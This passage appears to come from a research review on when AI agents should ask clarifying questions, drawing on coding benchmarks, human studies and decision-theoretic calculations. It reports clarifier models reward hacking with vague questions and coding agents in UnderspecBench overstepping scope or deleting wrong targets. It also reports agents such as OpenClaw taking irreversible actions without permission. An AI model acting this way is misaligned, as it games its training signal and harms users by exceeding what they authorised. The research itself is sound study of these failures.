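The sizes of the rewards help explain this. On an ambiguous query, asking earns 0.3 and not asking loses 0.3, a difference of 0.6. On a clear query, asking loses 0.3 compared with answering directly. If q is the probability that the query is ambiguous, the bonus alone favours asking when 0.6q > 0.3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. Scaling all the bonuses by the same factor doesn't change this threshold. Li and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model's rate of asking about clear queries did not rise steadily with the size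 of the bonus.

A model that can tell clear queries from ambiguous ones can avoid unnecessary questions. When Li and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked clarifying questions for 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. But the one-third threshold for acting without asking is the same for every query, when it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One-third may suit a question about a financial table, but it is far too high for deleting a database.

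Models can also learn to earn rewards by asking useless questions. If CLARITI's training had rewarded questions only for being answerable, the model could have earned rewards by asking for facts already in the report, such as a failed build's exit code when the user had just given it. Its training therefore checks for such repetition first and gives no reward to a set of questions that contains too much of it. A separate check penalises stock questions that would fit almost any report.

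In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the clarifier soon learned to keep asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. *InfoPO* (2026) calls this "open-question reward hacking" and describes how it could arise under its own reward, which depends on how much a reply changes the agent's next action. A generic question can draw a long reply that changes the agent's plans without supplying the missing fact.

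Deng and colleagues solved the problem by training with a stricter simulated customer, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." This taught the clarifier to ask specific questions, but it also discourages open questions that a real user could answer well, such as "Is there anything you want to keep?"

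## Whether asking improves results

A question is worth asking only if the user ends up with something closer to what they wanted. Measuring this requires knowing what the user wanted, so most researchers start with a complete task description and remove part of it. They then measure how much better an agent does when it can ask for the missing part.

### Software issues with a user to question

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had already confirmed that each issue contained enough information for a programmer to solve it. An agent solves an issue if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The agents worked under three conditions:

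1. The agent received the complete issue and had nobody to ask.
2. The agent received a shortened issue and had nobody to ask.
3. The agent received the shortened issue and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the complete one.

In the third condition, the agent's instructions said that the user had hidden some helpful details and told it to ask for them in no more than three exchanges. The simulated user answered only from the complete issue and, if the answer wasn't there, replied that it didn't have the information. For instance, one shortened issue said that a method failed on byte input but didn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, and the user named it.

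All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the shortened version, but significantly fewer than when they had the complete issue. The table shows how they did when they could ask. Its percentages combine the rates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues reported separately for issues where the agent learned which files to edit and issues where it didn't.

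| Model | Released | Issues solved with questions | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 62% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 2025 | 55% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 40% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | 28% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 2024 | 7% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5% | 2.6 |

The paper's headline result is that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%". This is the largest relative gain that any model achieved over working from the shortened issue without asking questions. A relative gain of about 74% could take an agent from solving 23% of issues to 40%, or from 4% to 7%, which would still be too few to make it useful to most programmers.

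Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-information performance, which implies that it solved about 70% of the complete issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 recovered about 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is less settled than the others. In an earlier version of the paper, it solved about 45% of issues with questions and recovered only 61% of its full-information performance. Its run without questions also covered only 100 of the 500 shortened issues, because it explored the code at such length and tried so many solutions that running all 500 would have been too expensive.

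Recovering 89% of full performance means closing less than 89% of the gap, because an agent can solve some shortened issues without asking anything. In later work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, questions from CLARITI, their small question-asking model, brought the coding agent to 88% of its full-information performance, compared with 54% without questions. Shortening the issues had lowered the agent's performance by 19.2 points, and the questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

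### What an agent does with the answers

Getting the information doesn't guarantee a better result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much information each model gained from the exchange by comparing numerical representations of what it had before and after. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost exactly the same amount, but Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 28%, because Sonnet was better at programming.

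Qwen 3 Coder extracted the most information and asked 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4. It was also the most rigid. The researchers had to add a compulsory phase in which it could only ask questions, because otherwise it started work without asking any. Even after the user told it which files to edit, it often searched the code and found the same files itself.

The Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Llama 3.1 asked few questions, and those were vague. For example, it asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user didn't know of any. DeepSeek-v2, by contrast, often asked about details of the code that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know.

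An agent can also make up for missing information without asking. One shortened issue concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years. With no user to consult, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly assumed what the fix should be. Models may also have seen some of these public issues in training. Both effects raise the scores agents get without asking, so asking looks less useful than it would be for private matters that no published standard covers, such as which of a user's backups are old.

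### How realistic the missing details are

Other features of the experiment probably make asking look more useful than it is. GPT-4o was told to write summaries from which an agent could not solve the issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these summaries with issues that real users had left vague, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. An agent that starts with most of the details has less to gain from asking for the rest. Some real issues are just as bare as the summaries, though, such as one that says little more than that a certain mathematical function needs ASCII printing.

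For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of real requests to avoid artificial gaps. They collected 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects and used the developers' discussions, code and tests to work out what each request had left unsaid. They found an average of 4.5 omissions per task. In one task, a user complained that importing a tab-separated file removed spaces it should have kept, but didn't say that the fix must not affect comma-separated files.

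Three coding agents, each paired with six models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. They failed most often because they didn't recover unstated requirements, which happened in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. Incomplete requests are therefore still a problem for 2026 models. But the agents had nobody to ask, so the study can't show how many of these failures asking would have prevented. A careful agent could have found some of the missing requirements in the existing code.

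### Whether agents ask when they have a choice

The gains in *Ambig-SWE* came from agents instructed to ask questions. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any, even about severely shortened issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which each agent received either a complete or a shortened issue at random and could decide whether to ask. They tried three sets of instructions, each stronger than the last. In the first, they told agents to ask if anything was unclear; in the second, to check carefully for missing details before starting; and in the third, that success depended on having all the details.

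The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of shortened issues on which the model asked a question, which should be high. The second is the same percentage for complete issues, which should be close to zero.

| Model | Ask if unclear | Check carefully first | Success depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
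| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models could tell complete issues from shortened ones at all reliably. At their best, Claude Sonnet 4 decided correctly 89% of the time (a separate figure from the 89% of performance it recovered) and the other model 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more strongly it was encouraged, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

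These results are poor considering how easy the task was. The shortened issues were a few abstract sentences and the complete ones were full of detail, so a model could have told them apart mostly by length. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it might have missed agents that discovered a gap later. However, the researchers say that models rarely recovered if they didn't engage early.

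With the mildest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 would have started work on 44% of the shortened issues without asking a question, so having a user available would not have helped it on those issues. Detecting missing information in a separate step from writing code may help. *Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a system that does this. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of shortened issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. Results from HiL-Bench, which uses software and database tasks, suggest that more recent models still often fail to ask for the information they need.

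### A test with people

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which real users answered questions from a system trained to clarify their requests. The task was to describe a picture well enough for an image generator to reproduce it.

They trained the assistant entirely on simulated conversations. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each one into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a full description. A judge, also a language model, checked which of the hidden details the description contained:

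reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

For each picture, the assistant held 32 conversations, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices it had made in the better-than-average ones. A detail the assistant could guess from the request would tend to appear in all 32, so it had little effect on the ranking, and the better conversations differed from the rest mostly in their questions.

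On 78 new pictures, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking questions and 27.7% when it asked them. The trained assistant recovered 13.6% without asking and 78.2% with questions. Training did not improve its guessing, so nearly all of its advantage came from the conversation. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered less.

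In the human study, Pranav M R and colleagues compared the same two assistants, having registered their plan in advance. They analysed 456 rounds by 76 people, each of whom did three rounds with each assistant. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote the final description, and the generator made one image from it.

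The main measures were how much closer the final description was to a reference description than the participant's first request was, and how much closer the resulting image was to the photograph. Both used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts or images and equals 1 when the representations point in the same direction.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
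|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity of description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |

The trained assistant roughly doubled both gains with fewer questions and in less time, although its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. After adjusting for the picture and the number of questions answered, its advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024). These adjusted figures are larger than the unadjusted differences in the table because they compare conversations of equal length, and people had shorter conversations with the trained assistant. The advantage was also significant without the adjustment.

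It is hard to say how much a difference of 0.014 would matter to someone looking at the two images, and the researchers acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't establish greater satisfaction. Both assistants improved on the participants' first requests, but the study had no group that went without questions, so some of that improvement may have come from rewriting the request rather than from the answers.

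The trained assistant had a clear advantage when people answered three to five questions. At four answers, the advantage was 0.057 for descriptions and 0.023 for images. There was no significant difference at zero or one answer, as one would expect if the benefit came from the conversation. Too few people answered all 15 questions to draw conclusions about conversations that long. Participants chose when to stop, so those who answered four questions may have differed from those who answered one in other ways, such as how hard they were trying.

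### When poor questions do harm

The study of image requests compared better questions with worse ones, but it didn't show whether the worse ones were better than none. Older research on web search suggests they may not be. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) gave people search tasks with clarifying questions of varying quality. Good questions helped participants find relevant information and left them more satisfied. Poor and even middling questions did harm, and the researchers concluded that people might do better with no questions than with ones like these.

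That study predates most of the models discussed here, and people using a search engine, unlike those using an agent, still pick through the results themselves. But it involved people, who can become distracted or annoyed by a question that misses the point. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* just replied that it didn't have the information and was as helpful as before on the next question.

### What simulated users leave out

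A simulated user is given the information that a clarifying question seeks. If researchers turned the backup example into a test, the user's complete description of the task would include a line about keeping the tax records, and any question close enough to the subject would reveal it. A real user might have forgotten that the records were on the server. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* even knew which files needed editing, which few people reporting a bug could say. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained this information and 38% of the others. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, but the gap suggests that the user's unusual knowledge inflated some of the scores. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than real ones.

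Simulated users also don't tire unless researchers program them to. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second version of their assistant with a user who might stop answering at any point. The chance that this user stopped after b questions or fewer was (b/B)^1.5, where B is the maximum number of questions. With a maximum of ten, the user had a 35% chance of answering no more than five. The researchers expected this to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. Instead, it recovered slightly less than the version trained with a patient user (65.9% against 69.1%), even when the user in the test was impatient.

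The formula for impatience ignores the quality of the questions, but real participants answered about two fewer questions per round with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering until they feel they have conveyed what is important. If so, the number of questions a person will tolerate depends partly on what the assistant has already asked.

Simulated users are less helpful than people in one respect. Researchers usually forbid them to volunteer information, to keep the tests fair. A real user who is asked for a cut-off date might reply "a year, but leave the tax records alone", which fills a gap the agent hadn't noticed. Real users can also look up answers they don't know.

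Simulated users also don't change their minds, because their goal is fixed before the conversation begins, and the test scores the agent against that goal. A question about how long to keep backups might make a real user realise that they need a retention policy, or that they would rather buy more storage and delete nothing. The study with people didn't test whether questions change users' goals either, because the target photograph stayed in view throughout. Participants still left out details they could see, and questions helped them supply some of these.

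One of the two main experiments evaluated results with the project's tests, and the other used a similarity score. Users did not judge the results in either, so neither experiment could show whether people check an agent's work less carefully after answering its questions.

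## Whether systems ask more when mistakes cost more

Most of the experiments described so far counted every failure equally, whether the agent misread a bug report or changed the wrong customer's order. But under the threshold rule, an agent should need much stronger evidence to act on a guess when nobody can undo the mistake. Developers now write versions of this principle into their models' instructions, and a 2026 benchmark varied how dangerous each task was to see whether coding agents became more careful.

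### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes a long description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that can't tell what a user wants should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The standard for agents is stricter. If the user's goals are unclear, an agent should err on the side of caution and minimise the irreversible costs that a misunderstanding could be expected to cause. (A later update, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles for users under 18.)

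OpenAI also describes three situations in which a model should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially damaging. The instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want. The user may have made a slip, such as leaving out the word "not". The instruction may also have an uncertain origin, as when a user pastes in a web page that contains a hidden command without reading it closely. The second situation would cover a user who orders the deletion of the retired machine's folder in the mistaken belief that another copy exists, but only if the agent suspected the mistake.

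In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives a fairly clear instruction to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the model points out that both steps could be hard to undo. It offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a wrong guess easier to reverse, so the agent needs less certainty before it acts.

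Under other rules, models should avoid trivial clarifying questions and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. OpenAI also worries that constant requests to confirm trivial actions would teach users to approve everything automatically. These rules resemble Horvitz's comparison of costs, but they don't set a probability at which a model should stop and ask.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appears to work under a similar rule. *Executing Actions with Care* is an unofficial copy of part of its instructions. If the copy is genuine, Anthropic tells the agent to consider "the reversibility and blast radius of actions". The agent may freely edit local files and run tests, but should check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or likely to affect shared systems. The stated reason is that pausing to confirm has little downside.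 The rule depends on how dangerous the action is, so it applies even when the user's instruction is clear.

A company's models may not follow such a rule even if the company writes it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines, using a model from the same developer as the judge. Anthropic's model complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Those models are now old, and the audit scored written replies, so it can't show whether an agent would pause before a destructive command. OpenAI has since built its own compliance tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

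### A benchmark that varies the danger

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduces UnderspecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then varied the instruction in three ways:

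1. Clarity of intent, at four levels. The clearest instructions state the action in full. The others leave out context and add hints that the agent is working on a live system.
2. Certainty of target, also at four levels. The clearest instructions give the full name of a single object, while the vaguest use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several.
3. Blast radius, at two levels. The instruction places the operation either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could reverse it.

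This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all. Only the wording of the instruction changed between versions. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the instruction.

The agents worked in isolated containers with approval requests switched off. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It counted as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong object, or used a broader or more destructive command than the task needed, such as cleaning up a whole directory to remove one file.

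The amount of damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to how often the agents acted or how often they succeeded safely. They acted in 65.5% of the low-impact runs and 64.0% of the high-impact ones. When they acted, they succeeded safely 42.4% of the time at low impact and 43.0% at high impact.

Those averages give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, the model that acted most often and whose rate of action changed least with danger. If the five combinations of model and software count equally, the share of runs with an action falls from 58.0% to 55.9%. The changes for individual combinations range from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 1.4. With at most 1,104 runs at each level, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 or 4 points, so the data are compatible with a small effect of danger but not a large one. In the kitchen experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people also responded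 only weakly to the stakes.

An unclear target had a much bigger effect, and it changed what the agents did more than whether they acted. Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the target was fully named and 59.5% when it was vaguest. Among the runs in which they acted, safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and the share that hit a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Overall, there were about 23 oversteps per hundred instructions with a fully named target and 54 with the vaguest one.

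Vague intent reduced safe success less. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 50.9% when intent was clearest to 29.4% when it was vaguest. The researchers found that agents could often work out a poorly worded action if only one object fitted the description, but could not make up for a missing target by guessing.

Even when the instruction named the target, about a third of the actions overstepped, mostly because the agent went beyond the authorised scope, though some of these instructions were vague about the action itself. In the backup example, if the agent couldn't ask, deleting was better than doing nothing only when its probability of being right was above 0.83. The agents given a named target were right 68% of the time, which is below that threshold.

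### Differences between models and software

The five combinations used three models and three frameworks, the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its commands. OpenCode is an open framework that works with different companies' models, while Claude Code comes from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Framework and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs with an action | Asked |
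|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but that range covers only runs in which an agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%.

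DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps, because it nearly always acted. It had 15.4 more safe successes and 19.3 more oversteps per hundred runs than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the harm from an overstep is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a safe success. The trade-off might be acceptable for temporary files, but hardly for a live database.

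Haiku overstepped less often because it acted less often. When it acted, it was no more reliable than DeepSeek-v4. If Haiku had asked questions only in the cases it would otherwise have got wrong, its remaining actions should have been unusually safe. DeepSeek-v4 may be the more capable model, which would hide some of the benefit of Haiku's questions.

### Why danger may not prompt a question

The researchers suggest that agents ask questions when they can see that a specific fact is missing. If an instruction mentions "the old branch" and the repository has four old branches, the agent can list them and ask which one the user means. A warning that the branch is on a live system shows that a mistake would be serious, but it doesn't point to a missing fact that the user could supply.

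In every combination, agents asked more often as the target became less certain. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs when intent was clearest, and in 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% at the three progressively less clear levels. The researchers interpret the final drop to mean that an extremely vague instruction gives the agent nothing definite to ask about. Haiku asked in 42.0% of runs when blast radius was low and 47.1% when it was high. The researchers describe this as flat, although it is one of the larger effects of danger in the study.

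The levels of intent complicate this account, because the less clear levels also include hints that the system is live. Haiku's increase from 33.9% to 63.1% could therefore be partly a reaction to danger, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of unclear intent.

A visible gap also isn't enough to make an agent ask. DeepSeek-v4 faced the same lists of possible targets as Haiku and asked in only 1.7% of runs. The researchers conclude that the tendency to ask depends mainly on the model, and that the framework affects whether the model acts on it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan, an analysis or a report of a trial run, without asking anything. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier because it gives the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this by adding or removing the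 tool.

They recommend choosing a framework with such a tool, but in their own results, asking more often did not make Codex-5.1-mini overstep less. The model acted less often in Codex than in OpenCode, but the whole reduction came from safe successes, which fell from 25.3% of runs in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. Oversteps stayed at about 32%. The two frameworks differ in other ways, so the tool may not have caused the drop in safe successes.

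Written rules about danger had no obvious effect either. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions includes a rule to check before risky actions, though the copy may not be genuine or match the version tested. The share of runs in which Haiku acted fell by 3.2 percentage points at high impact in both Claude Code and OpenCode. OpenCode may give similar instructions, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

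When an instruction is clear but dangerous, such as one that would delete the last copy of a folder, an agent may need to ask for approval instead of clarification. The researchers sorted runs without an action into asking, refusing and deferring, so they did not count approval requests separately. But an agent that paused for approval would not have acted, and the share of runs with an action hardly changed with the level of danger. Danger therefore can't have prompted many requests for either approval or clarification.

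A well-designed agent might in theory show the same flat response. In the backup example, raising the loss from 50 to 5,000 changes the agent's choice only if it is between 98% and 99.98% sure. An agent that always asked when in doubt would therefore have little room to become more cautious. The agents in UnderspecBench had plenty of room, because they acted on well over half of the vaguest targets and were nearly always wrong when they did.

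Agents also went beyond their authorised scope more often on tasks where a mistake could spread further. Some tasks involve a single object, such as one branch or one file, so even a bad mistake stays contained. Others involve mechanisms that many services share, such as traffic routing, alerts or limits on computing power. Agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs across the seven groups of more contained tasks, in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring.

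Safe successes made up another 12.6% of the infrastructure runs. A safe success can't also exceed the scope, so the agents must have acted in at least 90% of these runs, compared with about 65% overall. They held back least on infrastructure tasks, where a change could spread furthest. The researchers treat the infrastructure result as a trend, not a precise estimate. The paper lists seven infrastructure tasks but later mentions only three, so it's unclear how many the result is based on.

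### How far the result generalises

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger ones have since replaced all three. Liu and colleagues found in their paired tasks that newer models were not reliably better at stopping when they should, so it isn't safe to assume that a newer model would react more to danger.

The test also indicated the danger only through the wording of the instruction. An agent that inspected its surroundings found the same files and services whether the instruction described a contained system or a live one. A real production server would usually have other signs, such as customer data or recent traffic, and an agent might take these more seriously than a phrase in the prompt.

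Switching off approvals may have encouraged the agents to act, since a user who does this presumably doesn't want many interruptions. In normal use, an approval request might stop some of the oversteps. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the benchmark can't show how often an answer would have let an agent complete the task safely instead of guessing. It also accepts only one correct action per task, so it may occasionally penalise a reasonable alternative.

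### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out users' complaints about how agents had carried out their work. Among 6,623 complaints, 276 were about an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission, and 81 were about needless requests for permission or input.

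The ratio of more than three to one doesn't show that agents act too freely three times as often as they ask too much. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question because it makes a better story. But unauthorised actions may also be underreported, since users may never discover them, whereas they always see a needless question. Mittal and colleagues use the posts only to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each one is.

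Other complaints were more frequent than either. Users complained 863 times that agents ignored explicit instructions and 498 times that they did work outside the task. Asking clarifying questions won't necessarily help an agent that ignores the instructions it already has.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, each of whom read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure. On a scale from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (extremely serious), needless asking averaged 1.93, among the lowest scores. Participants considered acting without permission both relatively severe and hard to notice. Each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings, but the difference supports the usual assumption that a question does less harm than a serious mistake. Because the scenarios were short, the ratings don't show how someone would feel about an agent that asks fifty needless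 questions a day.

### Irreversible actions and high stakes

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied which actions people want to approve. Twenty computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They rated each task from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

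| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

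The students wanted to be asked about the email far more than about anything else, including the task with the highest stakes. All 20 wrote that OpenClaw had sent it without asking, even though many thought the email itself was good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user is unhappy that the agent acted without authorisation, not that it did the job badly. They suggest that people react more to actions being irreversible and visible to others than to high stakes as such.

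The comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers classed both the email and the file check as irreversible, so reversibility alone can't explain the difference between them. In the file check, OpenClaw only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. With the email, OpenClaw took the final step itself. The students may therefore have objected to losing the chance to check, which would also be a concern with high-stakes actions.

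Every student also did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing a draft. The students knew the email was going to a test account, which may have made them less worried than if it were going to a real professor. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an experiment that varied reversibility and visibility separately while holding the stakes constant.

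One student had explicitly told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought OpenClaw should have waited for someone to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The instruction specified the action and the recipient, so it had no obvious gap like those that prompted questions in UnderspecBench. The student might have noticed what was missing only after seeing the draft.

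## When the user's answer is wrong or missing

If OpenClaw had asked that student for permission to send the email but hadn't shown a draft, the student might have said yes and regretted it. The value of 8 for asking in the earlier backup calculations depends on the user always answering correctly.

### How accurate an answer has to be

Let e be the chance that the user gives the wrong answer when the agent asks whether its guess is right. As before, the guess is right nine times in ten, and asking always subtracts 1.

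| Agent's guess | User's answer | Probability | Result before subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 0.9(1 − e) | 10 |
| Right | No | 0.9e | 0 |
| Wrong | No | 0.1(1 − e) | 0 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.1e | −50 |

Multiplying each result by its probability, adding them up and subtracting 1 gives the value of asking:

9(1 − e) − 5e − 1 = 8 − 14e

Deleting without asking is worth 4, so asking is better if 14e is less than 4, which means e is below 28.6%. Asking can still be better with such unreliable answers because a wrong answer destroys files only when the agent's guess was also wrong. If the user errs one time in five, files are destroyed in 2% of cases, compared with 10% if the agent never asks.

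If a wrong deletion is worth −5,000, the last row contributes −500e instead of −5e, and asking is worth 8 − 509e. Deleting without asking is worth −491, which is worse than asking unless the user is wrong more than about 98% of the time. But doing nothing is worth 0, and asking is better than that only if e is below 8/509, or about 1.6%. If the user is wrong one time in twenty, asking and obeying the answer is worth about −17.

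Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for asking instead of guessing, but they also make it more important that the answers are reliable. Under OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, as Ahmed and colleagues quote it, a model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking for more input. The rule doesn't include the possibility that the input may be wrong.

An agent can treat the user's answer as evidence instead of simply obeying it. A "yes" from a user who errs one time in twenty raises the probability that the agent's guess is right from 0.9 to 0.994. With 5,000 at stake, deleting is better than doing nothing only if that probability is above 0.998, so the agent should still leave the files alone. But if two people with that error rate answered independently, and the agent deleted only when both said yes, asking would be worth 4.9 after subtracting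 1 for each question. The second question would achieve nothing if the second person just repeated the first one's mistake.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a related result for agents that keep a long-term memory of a user's preferences. When such an agent reads a statement that contradicts its memory, the user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement. Asking the user carries a penalty of κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. An agent that follows the answer should ask whenever its chance of error without asking exceeds κ + ε.

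By that rule, an agent whose guess is right nine times in ten should never ask someone who errs more than 10% of the time, even if asking carries no penalty. In the backup example, asking is worthwhile at error rates up to 28.6% when the stakes are low, but only up to 1.6% when they are high. The results differ because Hossain and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a mistaken "no" about the backups forgoes a gain of 10 and a mistaken "yes" loses 50 at low stakes or 5,000 at high stakes.

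In Hossain and colleagues' simulated benchmark, answers were right 92% of the time and the penalty for asking a question was an estimated 0.094, so the penalty plus the answer error rate (κ + ε) was about 0.17. Without asking, a rule that used only a statement's source and how recently the user had confirmed the old preference had an estimated error of 0.33. They call this comparison illustrative because they measured the penalty and the errors on different scales. They also say that their theorem is not evidence of how accurately real people answer.

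### How often people get it wrong

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) measured this in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. Each participant picked a category of Amazon products and read the description of one product, which then disappeared from the screen. A search system tried to find the product by asking whether various features were relevant to it, and participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". In one version, with 53 participants, the system ignored their answers and used the correct ones, while in the other, with 48, it used the answers they gave.

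Two similar studies of product search, *Learning to Ask* (2024, 26 participants) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020, 21 participants), also reported error rates. The last two columns below show what asking about the backups would be worth if users answered as these shoppers did and the agent treated "not sure" as if it had never asked. For comparison, the best the agent can do without asking is 4 when the penalty for a mistake is 50, and 0 when it is 5,000.

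| Study | Correct | Not sure | Wrong | Asking, if a mistake costs 50 | Asking, if a mistake costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, answers ignored | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 5.1 | −80.9 |
| Zou and colleagues, answers used | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 5.8 | −55.0 |
| *Learning to Ask* | 77% | 11% | 12% | 5.8 | −54.1 |
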